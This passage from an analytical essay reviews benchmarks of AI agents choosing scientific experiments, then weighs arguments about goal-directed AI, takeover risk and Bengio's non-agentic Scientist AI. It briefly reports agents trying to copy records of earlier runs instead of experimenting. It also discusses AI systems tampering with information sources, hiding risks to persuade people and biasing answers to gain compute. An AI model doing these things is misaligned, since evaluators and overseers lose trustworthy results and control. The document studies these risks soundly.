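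People keep some stages for themselves by choice. Ginkgo's staff could have let GPT-5 write instructions for the robots but chose not to. At Anthropic, people run the experiments, though Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate laboratory equipment, given suitable safeguards.

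## Are AI agents that predict well also good at choosing experiments?

In the GPT-5 and Ginkgo project, nobody gave the same plates to another method, so it is hard to say how well the model chose its mixtures. Benchmarks allow that comparison by having many agents run the same campaign on the same budget and scoring the results. They usually replace the laboratory with a simulation or with published measurements, which makes it practical to repeat the campaign many times. Some recent benchmarks also score an agent's predictions separately from its experiments, so we can see whether agents that predict well also choose good experiments.

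### Six campaigns with two pass marks

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) turns published experiments into six campaigns in which an agent chooses designs to test. A design may be a protein variant, an alloy or a set of reaction conditions. The agent starts with designs that scientists have already measured, from ten in one campaign to 2,088 in another. In each of three or four rounds, it sends a batch of new designs to a program that stands in for the laboratory and receives the results. It then submits a small program that predicts how good any design is.

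| Campaign | What the agent looks for | Designs available | Designs it can measure | Trials passed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease | More active versions of an enzyme that cuts DNA | 20,000 | 384 (1.9%) | 8 |
| Biosensor | Proteins that respond to lead but not to zinc | 677 | 30 (4.4%) | 7 |
| Propylene | Copper alloys that help turn carbon dioxide into propylene | 736 | 60 (8.2%) | 6 |
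| Suzuki | Conditions for a reaction that joins two molecules | 2,764 | 192 (6.9%) | 12 |
| Oxygen evolution | Metal oxides that help release oxygen from water | 3,419 | 192 (5.6%) | 13 |
| Coercivity | Iron, cobalt and nickel alloys that resist demagnetisation | 604 | 64 (10.6%) | 5 |

An agent must meet two thresholds to pass. The discovery threshold applies to the designs the agent measured and usually requires a minimum number of good ones, called hits. The learning threshold applies to the program the agent submits, which must rank designs that the agent could not measure.

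The ranking score gives the most weight to the designs ranked highest. Suppose three unseen designs beat a baseline by 3, 2 and 0 points. The first-ranked design's points count in full, the second's are divided by log₂ 3 (about 1.58), and the third's are divided by 2. The correct order scores 3 + 2/1.58, or 4.26. A program that ranks the 2-point design first, the 0-point design second and the 3-point design third scores 2 + 3/2, or 3.5, which is 82% of the maximum. The campaigns apply the same formula to the top 20 or top 100 designs.

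Wen and Liu wrote their own solution for each campaign and set the pass marks so that it passed with at least 10% to spare. They also checked that simple strategies, such as ordering designs at random, nearly always failed. So a pass means roughly that the agent did almost as well as a sensible program written by people who knew the data.

They tested ten models, each inside a coding agent, a program that lets the model write and run its own code. Each model tried every campaign three times, and 51 of the 180 trials passed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of its 18 trials (72%) and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passed 12 (67%). The table shows how many trials each model passed.

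| Model | Both marks | Discovery mark | Learning mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Opus 5.5 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Muse Wonder | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 129 failed trials, 29 missed only the discovery mark, 34 missed only the learning mark and 66 missed both. The two scores have a rank correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean they rank the trials identically and 0 that they are unrelated. If passing one mark were unrelated to passing the other, we would expect about 38 trials to pass both, but 51 did.

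Some models passed one mark much more often than the other. Sonnet 5.5 passed the learning mark more than twice as often as the discovery mark, while GPT-5.6 Luna did nearly the reverse. In one nuclease trial, Sonnet's program ranked unseen enzymes better than any other model's except Astra's. Sonnet also found 195 hits, more than the 190 it needed, but many were near-copies of each other, so they covered only 142 families of variants when the mark required 175. Opus 5.5 passed the learning mark in all three biosensor trials but found 16, 19 and 17 hits when it needed 21.

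### Good results can be bad data

The discovery and learning scores each depend on both choosing experiments and predicting results. An agent can only find hits by predicting which designs will be good, and it learns to predict from the experiments it chose. A low learning score may therefore mean that the agent analysed its data badly or that it collected the wrong data.

Wen and Liu give an example of the second problem. On the Suzuki campaign, they imagined an agent that already knew the 192 best sets of conditions and ordered exactly those. It scored more than twice the discovery mark, but their standard model, fitted to those results, missed the learning mark by 14%, presumably because it had seen hardly any poor conditions to compare with the good ones. On the oxygen campaign, always ordering the most promising designs led to worse predictions than spreading the orders evenly. To pass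 both marks, an agent therefore has to decide what share of its orders to use on designs it does not expect to be hits.

The propylene campaign shows two ways of getting this balance wrong. The agent searches 736 copper alloys, each containing one or two of 14 other metals at up to 5% in total. Fourteen of the alloys are hits, meaning that enough of the electric current goes into making propylene. The agent must find seven hits in 60 orders, when ordering at random would find about one. The data it starts with is misleading, because indium is useless in a half-and-half alloy with copper but is the best single metal to add in small amounts, while tin does well in a half-and-half alloy and poorly in small amounts.

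The scientists behind the original study had used Bayesian optimisation, as the mobile robotic chemist did. When Wen and Liu ran that method on their campaign, it found only four of the seven hits it needed, but a model fitted to its data cleared the learning mark by 7%. By contrast, in 19 of their 24 failures, the AI agents found enough hits and missed only the learning mark. In one, they missed only the discovery mark.

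Passing and failing agents found hits at similar rates in each round, so Wen and Liu conclude that the difference lay mainly in the final predictive model. That seems right, but we still don't know whether the failing agents fitted their models badly or used up their budget on alloys that were too alike. We could find out by giving one agent's measurements to another and checking whether the second writes a better program. This would be easy to do because the stand-in laboratory keeps a record of every order.

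The Bayesian optimisation result is also a reason not to treat the standard algorithm as the ideal way to choose experiments. A method that favours uncertain candidates can use orders on alloys that are informative but turn out to be poor. The original study used the method on a different set of candidates, and with only three rounds the method had little chance to use the results.

### What the campaigns fix in advance

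People chose each campaign's goal, the list of designs, the batch size, the number of rounds and both scores. Every order costs the same and returns the same kind of measurement, and an agent cannot order the same design twice. It cannot calibrate an instrument, set up a better test or add a design to the list. So the campaigns leave out the situations where looking ahead would help most, such as when the yeast laboratory spent four weeks setting up a chemical test.

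Some foresight is still needed. An agent that spreads its first batch widely gives up early hits to make better choices later, which is a simple form of look-ahead planning. Wen and Liu built their own solutions this way, first screening for coverage and then concentrating on what looked good. Anyone can write that plan down before the campaign starts. The benchmark does not compare a planner that looks several rounds ahead with a one-step rule that uses the same predictions, so its results do not show how much deeper planning would add.

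The list of designs can also reveal part of the answer. The biosensor's designers had already combined the protein changes they thought promising. A strategy that picks the longest combinations on the list and ignores every result exceeds the discovery mark by 10%, although its predictions then fail. An agent can therefore find hits here partly by noticing which designs earlier scientists thought worth making. Wen and Liu blocked the websites known to hold the answers, but they add that models may have memorised some published results.

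### Simulated experiments with known answers

When researchers simulate an experiment, they know the true answer and can calculate how informative each choice was. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes ten simulations, covering topics such as the spread of a disease, the growth of sea mammals and people's choices between money now and money later. The agent runs ten experiments and then predicts new results. The researchers scored each experiment by comparing its expected information gain with that of the best of 100 random ones.

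Of the six models, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments, and it also predicted well in several simulations. Qwen-32B, an open model from Alibaba, predicted well in some of them but chose less informative experiments. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that models that predict well do not necessarily design good experiments. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and each ran only five times per simulation, so the result is preliminary and may not describe current systems. The information score also rates each experiment separately, as one-step selection does, so it would not show whether an agent planned ahead.

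Background knowledge did not help much either. Models often predicted better when the researchers described the task as a set of unlabelled numbers than when they explained it. In some cases, models started with an assumption, such as that a signal fades evenly around one central point, and kept it when the data contradicted it. In the simulation about money, GPT-4o's predictions got worse as it ran more experiments.

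In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better way of choosing experiments makes up for such weaknesses. Their program asks language models for several competing explanations and runs the experiment for which the explanations' predictions differ most. They also created ActiveSciBench, which includes the 57 simulated enzyme reactions that Murphy later used and 45 simulated gene networks. For the gene networks, the program has to work out which genes affect which, and whether they activate or suppress each other.

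| Method | Enzyme reactions: right form of law | Gene networks: whole network right |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0% | 0% |
| Language model that can write code | 0% | 0% |
| Best method without a language model | 32% | 7% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 35% | 31% |

The main language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so its scores of zero are weak evidence about current agents. It usually gave a standard textbook law without checking which ingredients mattered. LLM-AutoSciLab has only a small lead on the enzyme reactions, and a method based on expected information gain beat it on the easiest ones, 78% to 56%. But on the hard ones, whose laws were outside the list that method started with, it scored zero and LLM-AutoSciLab scored 43%. When Kabra and colleagues removed the rule that picks experiments by disagreement, results fell substantially on every set of tasks, which is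 good evidence that the choice of experiments mattered.

LLM-AutoSciLab was also tested on NewtonBench, an older test that hides altered laws of physics. PySR, a formula-fitting program that chose no experiments, made accurate predictions for 75% of the laws but found the right form of only 24%. LLM-AutoSciLab predicted accurately for 82% and found the right form of 68%. On this test, choosing experiments helped a little with prediction and a great deal with finding the law. PySR often predicted well without finding the law, much as the orbit networks described earlier could predict the motion of planets without containing Newton's formula.

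### Interventions that did not help

An experiment can distinguish between explanations that observation cannot, as with the swollen cells, but only if the experimenter interprets the result correctly. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tests agents on simulated networks of four to seven variables, some of which affect others. The agent sees a small table of observations, can set a few variables to values it chooses, and then submits a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

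The comparison method is PC, a classical algorithm that tests which variables are independent of each other, links the rest and leaves a link's direction blank when observation cannot settle it. The researchers added a simple one-step rule for interventions. The program picks the variable with the most undecided links, raises it by three units and checks which neighbours shift. The score, F1, combines the share of submitted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows the agent found.

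| Method | Score without interventions | Score with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC, with the one-step rule for interventions | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |

Diagrams drawn at random without any data scored 23.6%. The interventions tripled the score of the classical program, PC, but did not improve either language model's score. Part of PC's gain comes from leaving many arrows blank until an intervention settles them, whereas Sonnet guesses from the start. Sonnet's small drop may be chance, and Sonnet did better than PC on the two levels with the least data.

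The models had to read the numbers directly and could not run code, which is a serious handicap. Tools for statistical tests did not help, because the models then ran more tests, intervened less and left out more arrows. Deb and colleagues describe their results as a check on the benchmark rather than a judgment of language models, which is fair because they tested only two models and eight networks at each level.

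An agent could also do badly here because it ignores its results. *ACED-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents diagnose and repair simulated systems, cites findings that language-model agents were insensitive to shuffled feedback and did worse than classical methods. If shuffling the results makes no difference, an agent must be relying on what it believed beforehand.

### Worlds with invented laws

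A language model may do well on a realistic task by recalling science from its training. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, tried to prevent this by inventing scientific laws. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five rules that do not hold on Earth. The paper's system, Albert, uses one language model in several roles. One proposes hypotheses and experiments, another decides which hypothesis to test next and when to stop, and a third runs the experiment.

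In the chemistry world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found all the rules and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics. The two models are hard to rank on a single scale of scientific ability because which one did better depended on the world. Both did more than recall textbook facts, since these rules are in no textbook.

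Rowstron and Chadha's scoring is generous because it counts only the best of three runs in each world, which inflates the scores of unreliable models, and does not subtract points for false rules. They also had to block access to the records of earlier runs, because some agents tried to use them instead of doing their own experiments.

A second task was closer to a self-driving laboratory. The agent mixes 40 ingredients to get the best material, loses points for each experiment after the first 15, and gets measurements with random errors. When the agents could write code, Gemini 3.1 used about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. Gemini's materials were better on average, but it lost more points for extra experiments and often wrote search programs too large to finish in the time allowed. GPT-5.4 usually found a promising mixture and tested small changes to it. Letting agents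 write code, or giving them a memory of strategies that had worked before, improved results surprisingly little overall.

These differences are about how much to explore and when to stop, so a score for the information gained from single experiments would miss them. The task does not show a need for long plans either, because a one-step rule can decide when to stop by comparing the expected gain from one more experiment with the resources it would use.

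### Does choosing your own experiments help you learn?

In all these comparisons, agents choose their own experiments. A controlled experiment can also test what happens when somebody else chooses and the learner sees the same results. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, ran such a test with 306 adults, who had to work out which of four objects switch on a machine. In one version, any one of the working objects is enough, and in the other, all of them must be on the machine together.

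A third of the participants chose their own tests. Another third each watched one of these people's tests and results, so both had the same evidence. The rest proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's. The table gives results for the harder version, where all the special objects must be present.

| Group | Found the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their own tests | 69% | 82% |
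| Watched someone else's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but saw someone else's results | 12% | 57% |

Expected information gain cannot explain the difference between the first two groups, because they saw the same results. People who choose a test know which idea they want to check, while watchers have to guess why someone ran it. Watchers may also have paid less attention. The third group's very low score fits the first of these explanations, but some of its members may have confused their own tests with the ones whose results they saw.

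Six language models did the same task, but only in the condition where they chose their own tests. Samiei and colleagues write that models do not consistently gain from choosing, but their experiment cannot show this because no model watched someone else's tests. On the harder version of the task, GPT-5 solved 22 of 24 trials and DeepSeek's chat model solved one, while 34 of the 51 adults who explored solved it. The researchers also write that even strong models generally fell short of the top human participants, but they defined those participants as the people who got everything right, so no model could have outscored them.

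The task needs little planning. Someone who knew the two possible rules could always identify the special objects with nine tests: each object alone, then all four together, then each group of three. The adults who explored averaged 9.6 tests in the harder version. But the researchers told them about the two rules only afterwards, so they had to think of the rules themselves, as the students with BigTrak did.

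### Look-ahead, exploration or interpretation?

An agent that predicts well but chooses experiments badly may be failing to look ahead, exploring too little, or misreading the results that should guide its next choice. Of these explanations, the benchmarks give the least support to a failure to look ahead. In the causal networks, a one-step rule was enough to triple the classical program's score, and the language models had the same interventions available. They either chose poor variables to intervene on or could not interpret the effects.

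The coercivity campaign, which agents passed least often, supports a similar reading. The best alloys lie in two separate regions, but the agent is not told how many regions there are, and half of its discovery score depends on the region it covers less well. In nine of the 30 trials, the agent never reached the second region. A poor model could explain this poor exploration, because coercivity changes about five times faster with iron than with cobalt. When Wen and Liu used a model that treated all directions alike, even their own strategy found only one of the best alloys in the region it covered less well.

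A one-step rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty passed both marks with a model that allowed for the direction, whatever the order of the alloy list. Another one-step rule, expected improvement, scored far below the discovery mark with the same model. So an agent could pass the hardest campaign without planning ahead if it had the right model and explored enough. But Wen and Liu knew the full data when they wrote their model, whereas an agent has to discover that iron matters more.

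In the biosensor campaign, by contrast, exploring makes an agent more likely to fail. An agent needs 21 hits from 30 orders, so it can miss at most nine times. In the trials that passed, about 70% of the first batch were hits, while the failing trials reached that rate only in the last round. An agent that had already missed too often could not pass by learning quickly from the first ten results, so a good first guess mattered more than any plan.

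The benchmarks show that today's agents could improve a lot by modeling their data better and choosing the next experiment better, even without planning further ahead. But the benchmark tasks involve almost no setup or calibration, so the results are not evidence that planning ahead is useless.

### Does the gap close as models improve?

Newer and stronger models are better at both predicting and choosing experiments. In Rowstron and Chadha's invented worlds, scores rose with release date from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5, and most of the rise came in the six months before June 2026. In Autonomous Science Bench, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, missed both marks in 17 of its 18 trials, while GPT-6 Astra missed both in only one.

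It is less clear whether the two skills become more equal in better models. Astra passed each mark 15 times, but Terra and Muse Wonder, which had much weaker results overall, also passed the two marks equally often, at 11 times each for Terra and nine for Muse Wonder. Opus 5.5 still predicted better than it chose experiments. It failed the biosensor campaign all three times, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed it twice, and Luna's 18 trials cost $6.91 in total, against $172.90 for Opus. The models also ran in different coding agents and with different reasoning-time settings, so the table does not isolate the effect of a better model.

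Astra passed 2.6 times as many trials as Luna but cost 28 times as much. The extra cost may be worthwhile in a real laboratory, where a wasted round of experiments can cost far more than the $190 that Wen and Liu paid for all of Astra's trials.

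## Does choosing experiments make a system pursue goals in the world?

The agents in these benchmarks could only order tests from a list. They could not hire help, buy equipment or extend their budgets. Defenders of the consequentialism thesis have much larger projects in mind. They argue that a system able to complete one would have to pursue an outcome by whatever steps served it, because nobody could list the steps in advance. Barnett and Gillen (2024) set out this argument in detail in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. Both belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, like Yudkowsky and Soares, but they wrote that the views were their own.

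### The argument from large-scale science

Barnett and Gillen have in mind AI systems that could speed up a project like curing cancer about thirtyfold. Their argument has four steps.

1. People can describe the outcome of such a project but not the actions that lead to it, because nobody knows them yet. It is like telling someone to bake a cake without giving them a recipe.
2. The obstacles are new and varied. Researchers may lack a skill, run short of money, or find that two sets of data disagree.
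3. Nobody can work out a response to every obstacle beforehand, so the system has to work out responses as obstacles appear.
4. To do that, it must have some way of recognising which actions lead to the outcome. Its behaviour will therefore be well described as taking actions to achieve outcomes.

A hypothetical example supports the third step. Suppose a project meets ten obstacles in a row, each of which can take ten forms, and the right response depends on everything that has happened so far. A table of responses prepared in advance would need about 11 billion entries, while a system that waits to see each obstacle has to work out only ten responses.

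Barnett and Gillen do not claim that such a system would pursue its outcome perfectly or by any means necessary. They compare it to a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from being knocked over. They also accept that the system could have constraints on its behaviour. They think the danger arises because current training methods specify goals and constraints very imprecisely, so a capable system would probably have the wrong ones.

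### Measuring whether a goal is about outcomes

They define a goal about outcomes with mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. (Expected information gain is the mutual information between an experiment's result and the answer to the question.) The definition is

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

Here a stands for the system's early actions, s for the later state of the world, g for whether the system achieved the goal, and ε for a small number. Once we know the later state, knowing the early actions adds almost no information about whether the system achieved the goal. For a constraint, once we know the early actions, knowing the later state adds almost no information about whether the system obeyed it.

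Suppose the yeast laboratory is equally likely to use only its own equipment or to take another group's robot time without asking. It has an even chance of finding the gene either way. The table shows how many bits each piece of information adds.

| What counts as success | Learning the method, if we already know whether the laboratory found the gene | Learning whether the laboratory found the gene, if we already know the method |
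|---|---|---|
| Finding the gene | 0 | 1 |
| Using only its own equipment | 1 | 0 |
| Finding the gene with only its own equipment | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The top row is a goal about outcomes and the middle row is a constraint. Most real tasks resemble the bottom row. Barnett and Gillen's example is chess, where the goal is checkmate and the constraint is to make only legal moves. They expect the outcome goal to drive most of a system's problem-solving.

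A thermostat satisfies the definition, because we can tell whether it has succeeded from the room's temperature alone. So does a program that picks the next growth test that will leave the least uncertainty. The definition doesn't measure how ambitious a goal is, so it can't show that choosing experiments is dangerous. An argument for that has to rest on the variety of obstacles a system can overcome.

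### Does science aim at a known outcome?

Barnett and Gillen's main example is the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb in three years. It fits their first step well because its leaders knew what they wanted to make but not how to make it. Their other examples include the Apollo Program, the Human Genome Project, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, quantum mechanics and modern microbiology.

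The claim that discovery requires working towards a distant outcome is more convincing for engineering projects and cures than for much of basic science. The people who first saw microbes through a microscope could not have described modern microbiology and then worked towards it. Physicists developed quantum mechanics without setting out to, by trying to explain particular results, such as the colours of light that hot objects give off, and each explanation raised new questions. A researcher who repeatedly picks the most puzzling result and tries to explain it may discover a great deal without representing any distant outcome.

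The size of the task also matters. Barnett and Gillen say that an AI that writes fairly simple code, for example, could be both useful and safe, because such work lacks the properties they describe. Their argument therefore doesn't cover Eve or the mobile robotic chemist, which had narrow tasks and a fixed set of actions.

The Manhattan Project employed many thousands of people, most of them in narrow jobs. One could say that the project as a whole was pursuing a bomb, but not that everyone who worked on it was. A laboratory might similarly divide work among AI systems, with one proposing explanations, another choosing tests and a third operating the robots. Barnett and Gillen could fairly reply that something has to coordinate the parts when plans fail. If AI does nearly all the work, as a thirtyfold speed-up implies, the coordinator will probably be an AI too. Even so, fewer systems would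 have to overcome every kind of obstacle if the work were divided.

### What a description of behaviour leaves open

The third step also leaves out a middle option, in which a system learns general habits from practice instead of preparing a response to every obstacle or working out each one from scratch. The policies in Deep Adaptive Design do this when they choose a useful first experiment without searching. Barnett and Gillen answer that practice fails when a new class of obstacle appears, whereas a system that stores the outcome it is after can try to find a new route. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on how often science produces obstacles unlike any the system has practised on. They also argue that a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. A well-practised policy could do that too, so this success would not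 show which kind of system we had.

Calling a system "well described as" pursuing goals is a claim about its behaviour. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay about AI risk, explains when such a description is useful. Suppose a rat has learned to take three steps and press a lever for food. If we move it back and it takes six steps to reach the lever, we predict its behaviour better by treating it as having a goal than by listing its movements. The essay gives two criteria. The first is coherence, meaning that the animal's parts work towards one end. An ant with a parasite that makes it climb grass, where a grazing animal will eat it, lacks coherence over a day because some of its behaviour keeps it alive and some gets it killed. The second is flexibility in getting round obstacles. A cactus lacks this because it grows spines even in a greenhouse with no animals to deter.

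The essay accepts that AI systems will probably have both properties, and so can be said to have goals. But it argues that stories of AI takeover also require a system to come to prefer certain outcomes whatever the context, including outcomes after its current task has ended, and to plan to bring them about. A laboratory system could overcome every obstacle to finding the yeast gene without having any preference about what happens after the campaign.

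Barnett and Gillen's wording has a similar gap. They first argue that a system able to do hard science will be *capable of* acting for outcomes, then conclude that we should describe it as acting for them. But most people who could organise a bank robbery are not organising one. They say in a footnote that they have assumed only enough to show that a powerful AI will be capable of robustly producing particular outcomes. Their worry about training is meant to show that the system would actually act for outcomes, and it may be right, but it does not follow from the nature of science.

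### Someone has to experiment, but who?

The thought experiment in which even the world's best reasoner has to run experiments seems to strengthen Barnett and Gillen's case, because if nobody can do science without experiments, a system that does science has to affect the world. The essay containing the thought experiment divides research output into three factors: how many experiments researchers run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. Choosing well depends partly on reasoning and partly on "taste", a feel for which experiments will be informative. Taste comes mostly from experience in a particular field, so a system that had only read about experiments would probably start with less of it.

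None of this requires one system to do everything. The same essay notes that human organisations already divide the work of interpreting evidence, proposing experiments and running them, though the work goes faster when those parts fit together well. The need for experiments also gives some protection against dangerous new technologies, because nobody can develop one from first principles alone, and the materials and machines required may reveal the work. The exception is a field with a perfect simulation, where a system could run its experiments on a computer.

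Barnett and Gillen reply that keeping people in charge would slow the work too much. They consider a system that has to learn new facts and skills during a project, as scientists on the Manhattan Project did when they invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations. A person directing the system's learning would have to understand the problem and know what the system could not yet do, and the system would know both sooner. Some skills also look useful only in hindsight, so the person might stop the system from learning something it needed. If the person simply approves whatever the system asks to learn, the system is in effect directing its own learning. Barnett and Gillen think this is the most likely result of a naive attempt to keep people involved.

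How much people slow down research depends on what else is slow. Suppose a biology campaign takes 100 days, with 60 spent waiting for cells and instruments, 30 on analysis and 10 on decisions made by people. If an AI makes the analysis instant, the campaign takes 70 days. Taking people out of the decisions as well cuts that to 60, a saving of 14%. A mathematics project with 90 days of analysis, 10 days of decisions and no waiting would take 10 days once the analysis was instant, and almost no time if people were also taken out of the decisions.

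The speed argument is strongest for mathematics and computing, and weaker for laboratory science. A thirtyfold speed-up would cut the biology campaign from 100 days to just over three, which removing people alone could not achieve. The campaign would need faster experiments, more of them running at once, or a way of choosing experiments that made most of them unnecessary. If an AI could choose that well, the ten days of human decisions would become the main delay, and the pressure to remove people would grow.

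### Can science be fenced in like chess?

A chess program searches many moves ahead for a winning position, yet it doesn't stop anyone from switching it off. Some critics of Barnett and Gillen think science could work the same way. A system could aim for good scientific output, judged by fixed criteria, without considering the output's effects on the world. On this view, it would learn to go straight from data to answers, because predicting the answers' effects would take extra work and earn no extra reward.

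A chess-playing system is easy to confine to the game because a programmer can state the legal moves exactly and nothing outside the board helps it win. Formal mathematics has both advantages. Software can check each step of a proof, so a system could search for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one of Barnett and Gillen's own examples, without any model of the world.

A good fusion rocket design has to work when someone builds it with metal that has whatever flaws the factory leaves in it, so a system that ignores such things will design worse rockets. People also have to judge whether the research is good, and they do so partly by how useful they expect it to be. The system may therefore learn a good deal about people and what persuades them, even if nobody rewards it for anything outside the laboratory.

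One compromise is to have the system design a rocket for a hypothetical world that resembles ours enough to test the design. Its choices would then depend on what happens in the model, not in the real future. Critics and defenders of Barnett and Gillen's argument disagree about whether training would produce such a system. The critics expect training to favour whatever is simplest for the task. The defenders answer that aiming at a modelled future is no simpler than aiming at the real one, and that nobody knows how to define a successful cure for cancer except by what happens to patients.

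A self-driving laboratory can have a fixed list of actions, as in chess, while its results depend on the physical world, as with a rocket. The 2004 yeast robot could choose only from 360 permitted tests, but it ran them on real yeast, and a broken incubator could ruin the results. Knowledge of incubators would therefore have helped it. Such a system can benefit from modelling the world outside its experiments even if the only action available to it is another growth test. For physical experiments, then, limiting a system's actions is a better way to contain it than limiting its knowledge of the world.

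### An AI that proposes experiments for people to run

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose an AI system that would do science without having goals (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). They call it Scientist AI, and it is unrelated to King's class of AI Scientists. They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have very few possible actions and no goals.

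It would have two parts. A world model would generate causal theories and give each one a probability based on how well it fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability. An inference machine would then answer questions by averaging over the theories. The biologists with the swollen cells might ask how likely a cell is to swell if they switch the gene on. Their three explanations give 80%, 50% and 50%, so if the explanations are equally likely, the answer is 60%. A system that had settled on one explanation would have given 80% or 50% with too much confidence.

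Scientist AI's training would also differ from reinforcement learning, in which a system can earn more reward by changing its surroundings. Scientist AI would train on a fixed dataset and could improve its score only by changing its own parameters. Any consistent question would have a single probability as its ideal answer, so the system would have no choice between equally good answers. It would also keep no memory between questions.

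The system would help with experiments in the following way.

1. It starts with the data so far and a set of weighted theories.
2. An experiment generator proposes experiments, favouring those with high expected information gain about the theories.
3. Another copy of the system estimates whether a proposed experiment could cause harm, and blocks it if the risk is too high.
4. People run or simulate the experiments, the results join the data, and the cycle starts again.

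The generator learns from simulated results. For each one, the computer picks an experiment, a theory and an outcome that the theory allows. It then scores the outcome by taking the logarithm of its probability under that theory divided by its average probability over all theories. Suppose the experiment switches the gene on, the theory is that the gene causes swelling, and the cell swells. If the theory gave swelling a probability of 80% and the average was 60%, the score is log₂(0.8/0.6), or about 0.42 bits. Averaged over many simulated cells, the score is 0.06 bits per cell, which is the expected information gain. An accurate generator could therefore choose good experiments without being rewarded for laboratory results.

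As described, the generator scores experiments one at a time, a form of one-step selection. It chooses among them at random, favoring better ones, instead of always taking the best. That makes its proposals more varied and may help when the theories are wrong.

Nobody has yet built this system at full scale. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried the theory-generating method only in narrow domains and on theories short enough for a fairly small network to write. They think specialised systems may be enough for most scientific research for now.

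### Is an answering machine really without goals?

One objection is that seeking information is already a way of acting. Bengio and colleagues partly accept this, warning that a system designing experiments might tamper with the sources of its information. They propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and treating the system's own computation as outside the world it reasons about. These measures help against tampering that designers can describe, so they work best when experiments come from a list of growth tests and worst when they are written in ordinary language.

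A system that never acts can still learn what causes what, because the people in this cycle intervene and their results go into the data. The causal hierarchy theorem limits only what anyone can conclude from observations alone. The system may learn more slowly, as the adults who watched other people's tests did.

Another problem is that answers change the world when people act on them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that affects the election. If either of two forecasts would come true once published, a system trained only for accuracy could give either, and its choice would shape the result. They propose asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and having a second copy judge whether releasing the answer could do harm. The problem is mild for most scientific questions. For example, reporting which yeast gene makes an enzyme doesn't change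 which gene makes it. The problem is more serious for predictions about people, such as which research topics will grow.

Critics also doubt that answering and acting are as separate as the proposal requires. A program that only rates chess moves is in effect playing chess if somebody always makes the move it rates highest. Similarly, a team that runs every experiment Scientist AI suggests forms a loop with the system that pursues discoveries. Bengio and colleagues recognize that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, and they propose using the guardrail to prevent this.

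An agent trying to get an experiment done would change its advice if it expected people to refuse, perhaps by hiding a risk, but a system that only estimates information gain would give the same estimate whether or not people were going to run the experiment. This difference depends on successful training, since a system that had learned to influence people could also produce estimates. Even successful training would protect people only from manipulation. If they approve everything without understanding it, a harmful experiment that the guardrail misses will go ahead.

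### LawZero's later version

Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop these ideas. The talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes the system as a theoretical scientist that tries to understand data but plans no experiments, though people could later use its predictions for planning. This separates understanding from choosing experiments more than the earlier proposal did.

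Bengio also suggests measuring agency in bits. In Go, perhaps one move in a hundred is good, and a player needs about a hundred good moves to win. Random play would win with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which corresponds to about 664 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of possible predictors that could do as well by chance. He concludes that training is very unlikely to produce a highly agentic predictor by accident.

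Rarity alone is weak evidence that training won't produce agents, because programs that play Go well are just as rare and training still finds them by rewarding wins. The measure also gives a harmless Go program a high score, so it tracks skill more than danger. The argument holds only if training does not reward agency, and Bengio sets two conditions for this. The system must not interact with the world in both directions during training, and training must not reward it for reducing its prediction errors after people start using it. Otherwise, the system could benefit from biased answers that lead its engineers to give it more computing power.

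Those conditions are harder to meet when a system proposes experiments, because its proposals decide what data it trains on next. If the training score covered several rounds, the system could improve it by proposing experiments with predictable results. A laboratory could probably avoid this by treating the data as fixed in each round and giving no credit for accuracy in later rounds. Training would then be as short-sighted as one-step selection.

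LawZero's plan also separates facts from claims. Training data would state "X is true" only when people are sure of X, as with a proven theorem, and would otherwise state that someone wrote X. A-Lab's original report of 41 novel compounds would enter as a claim, and the system would have to judge whether it was true. Bengio expects that, with enough data and computing power, such a system could be trusted when it is confident, though it might fail to reveal some things it has worked out. He also says he can't completely rule out that the words it uses to express its theories will drift in meaning. The talk presents a plan with theoretical arguments but no test of a system doing science.

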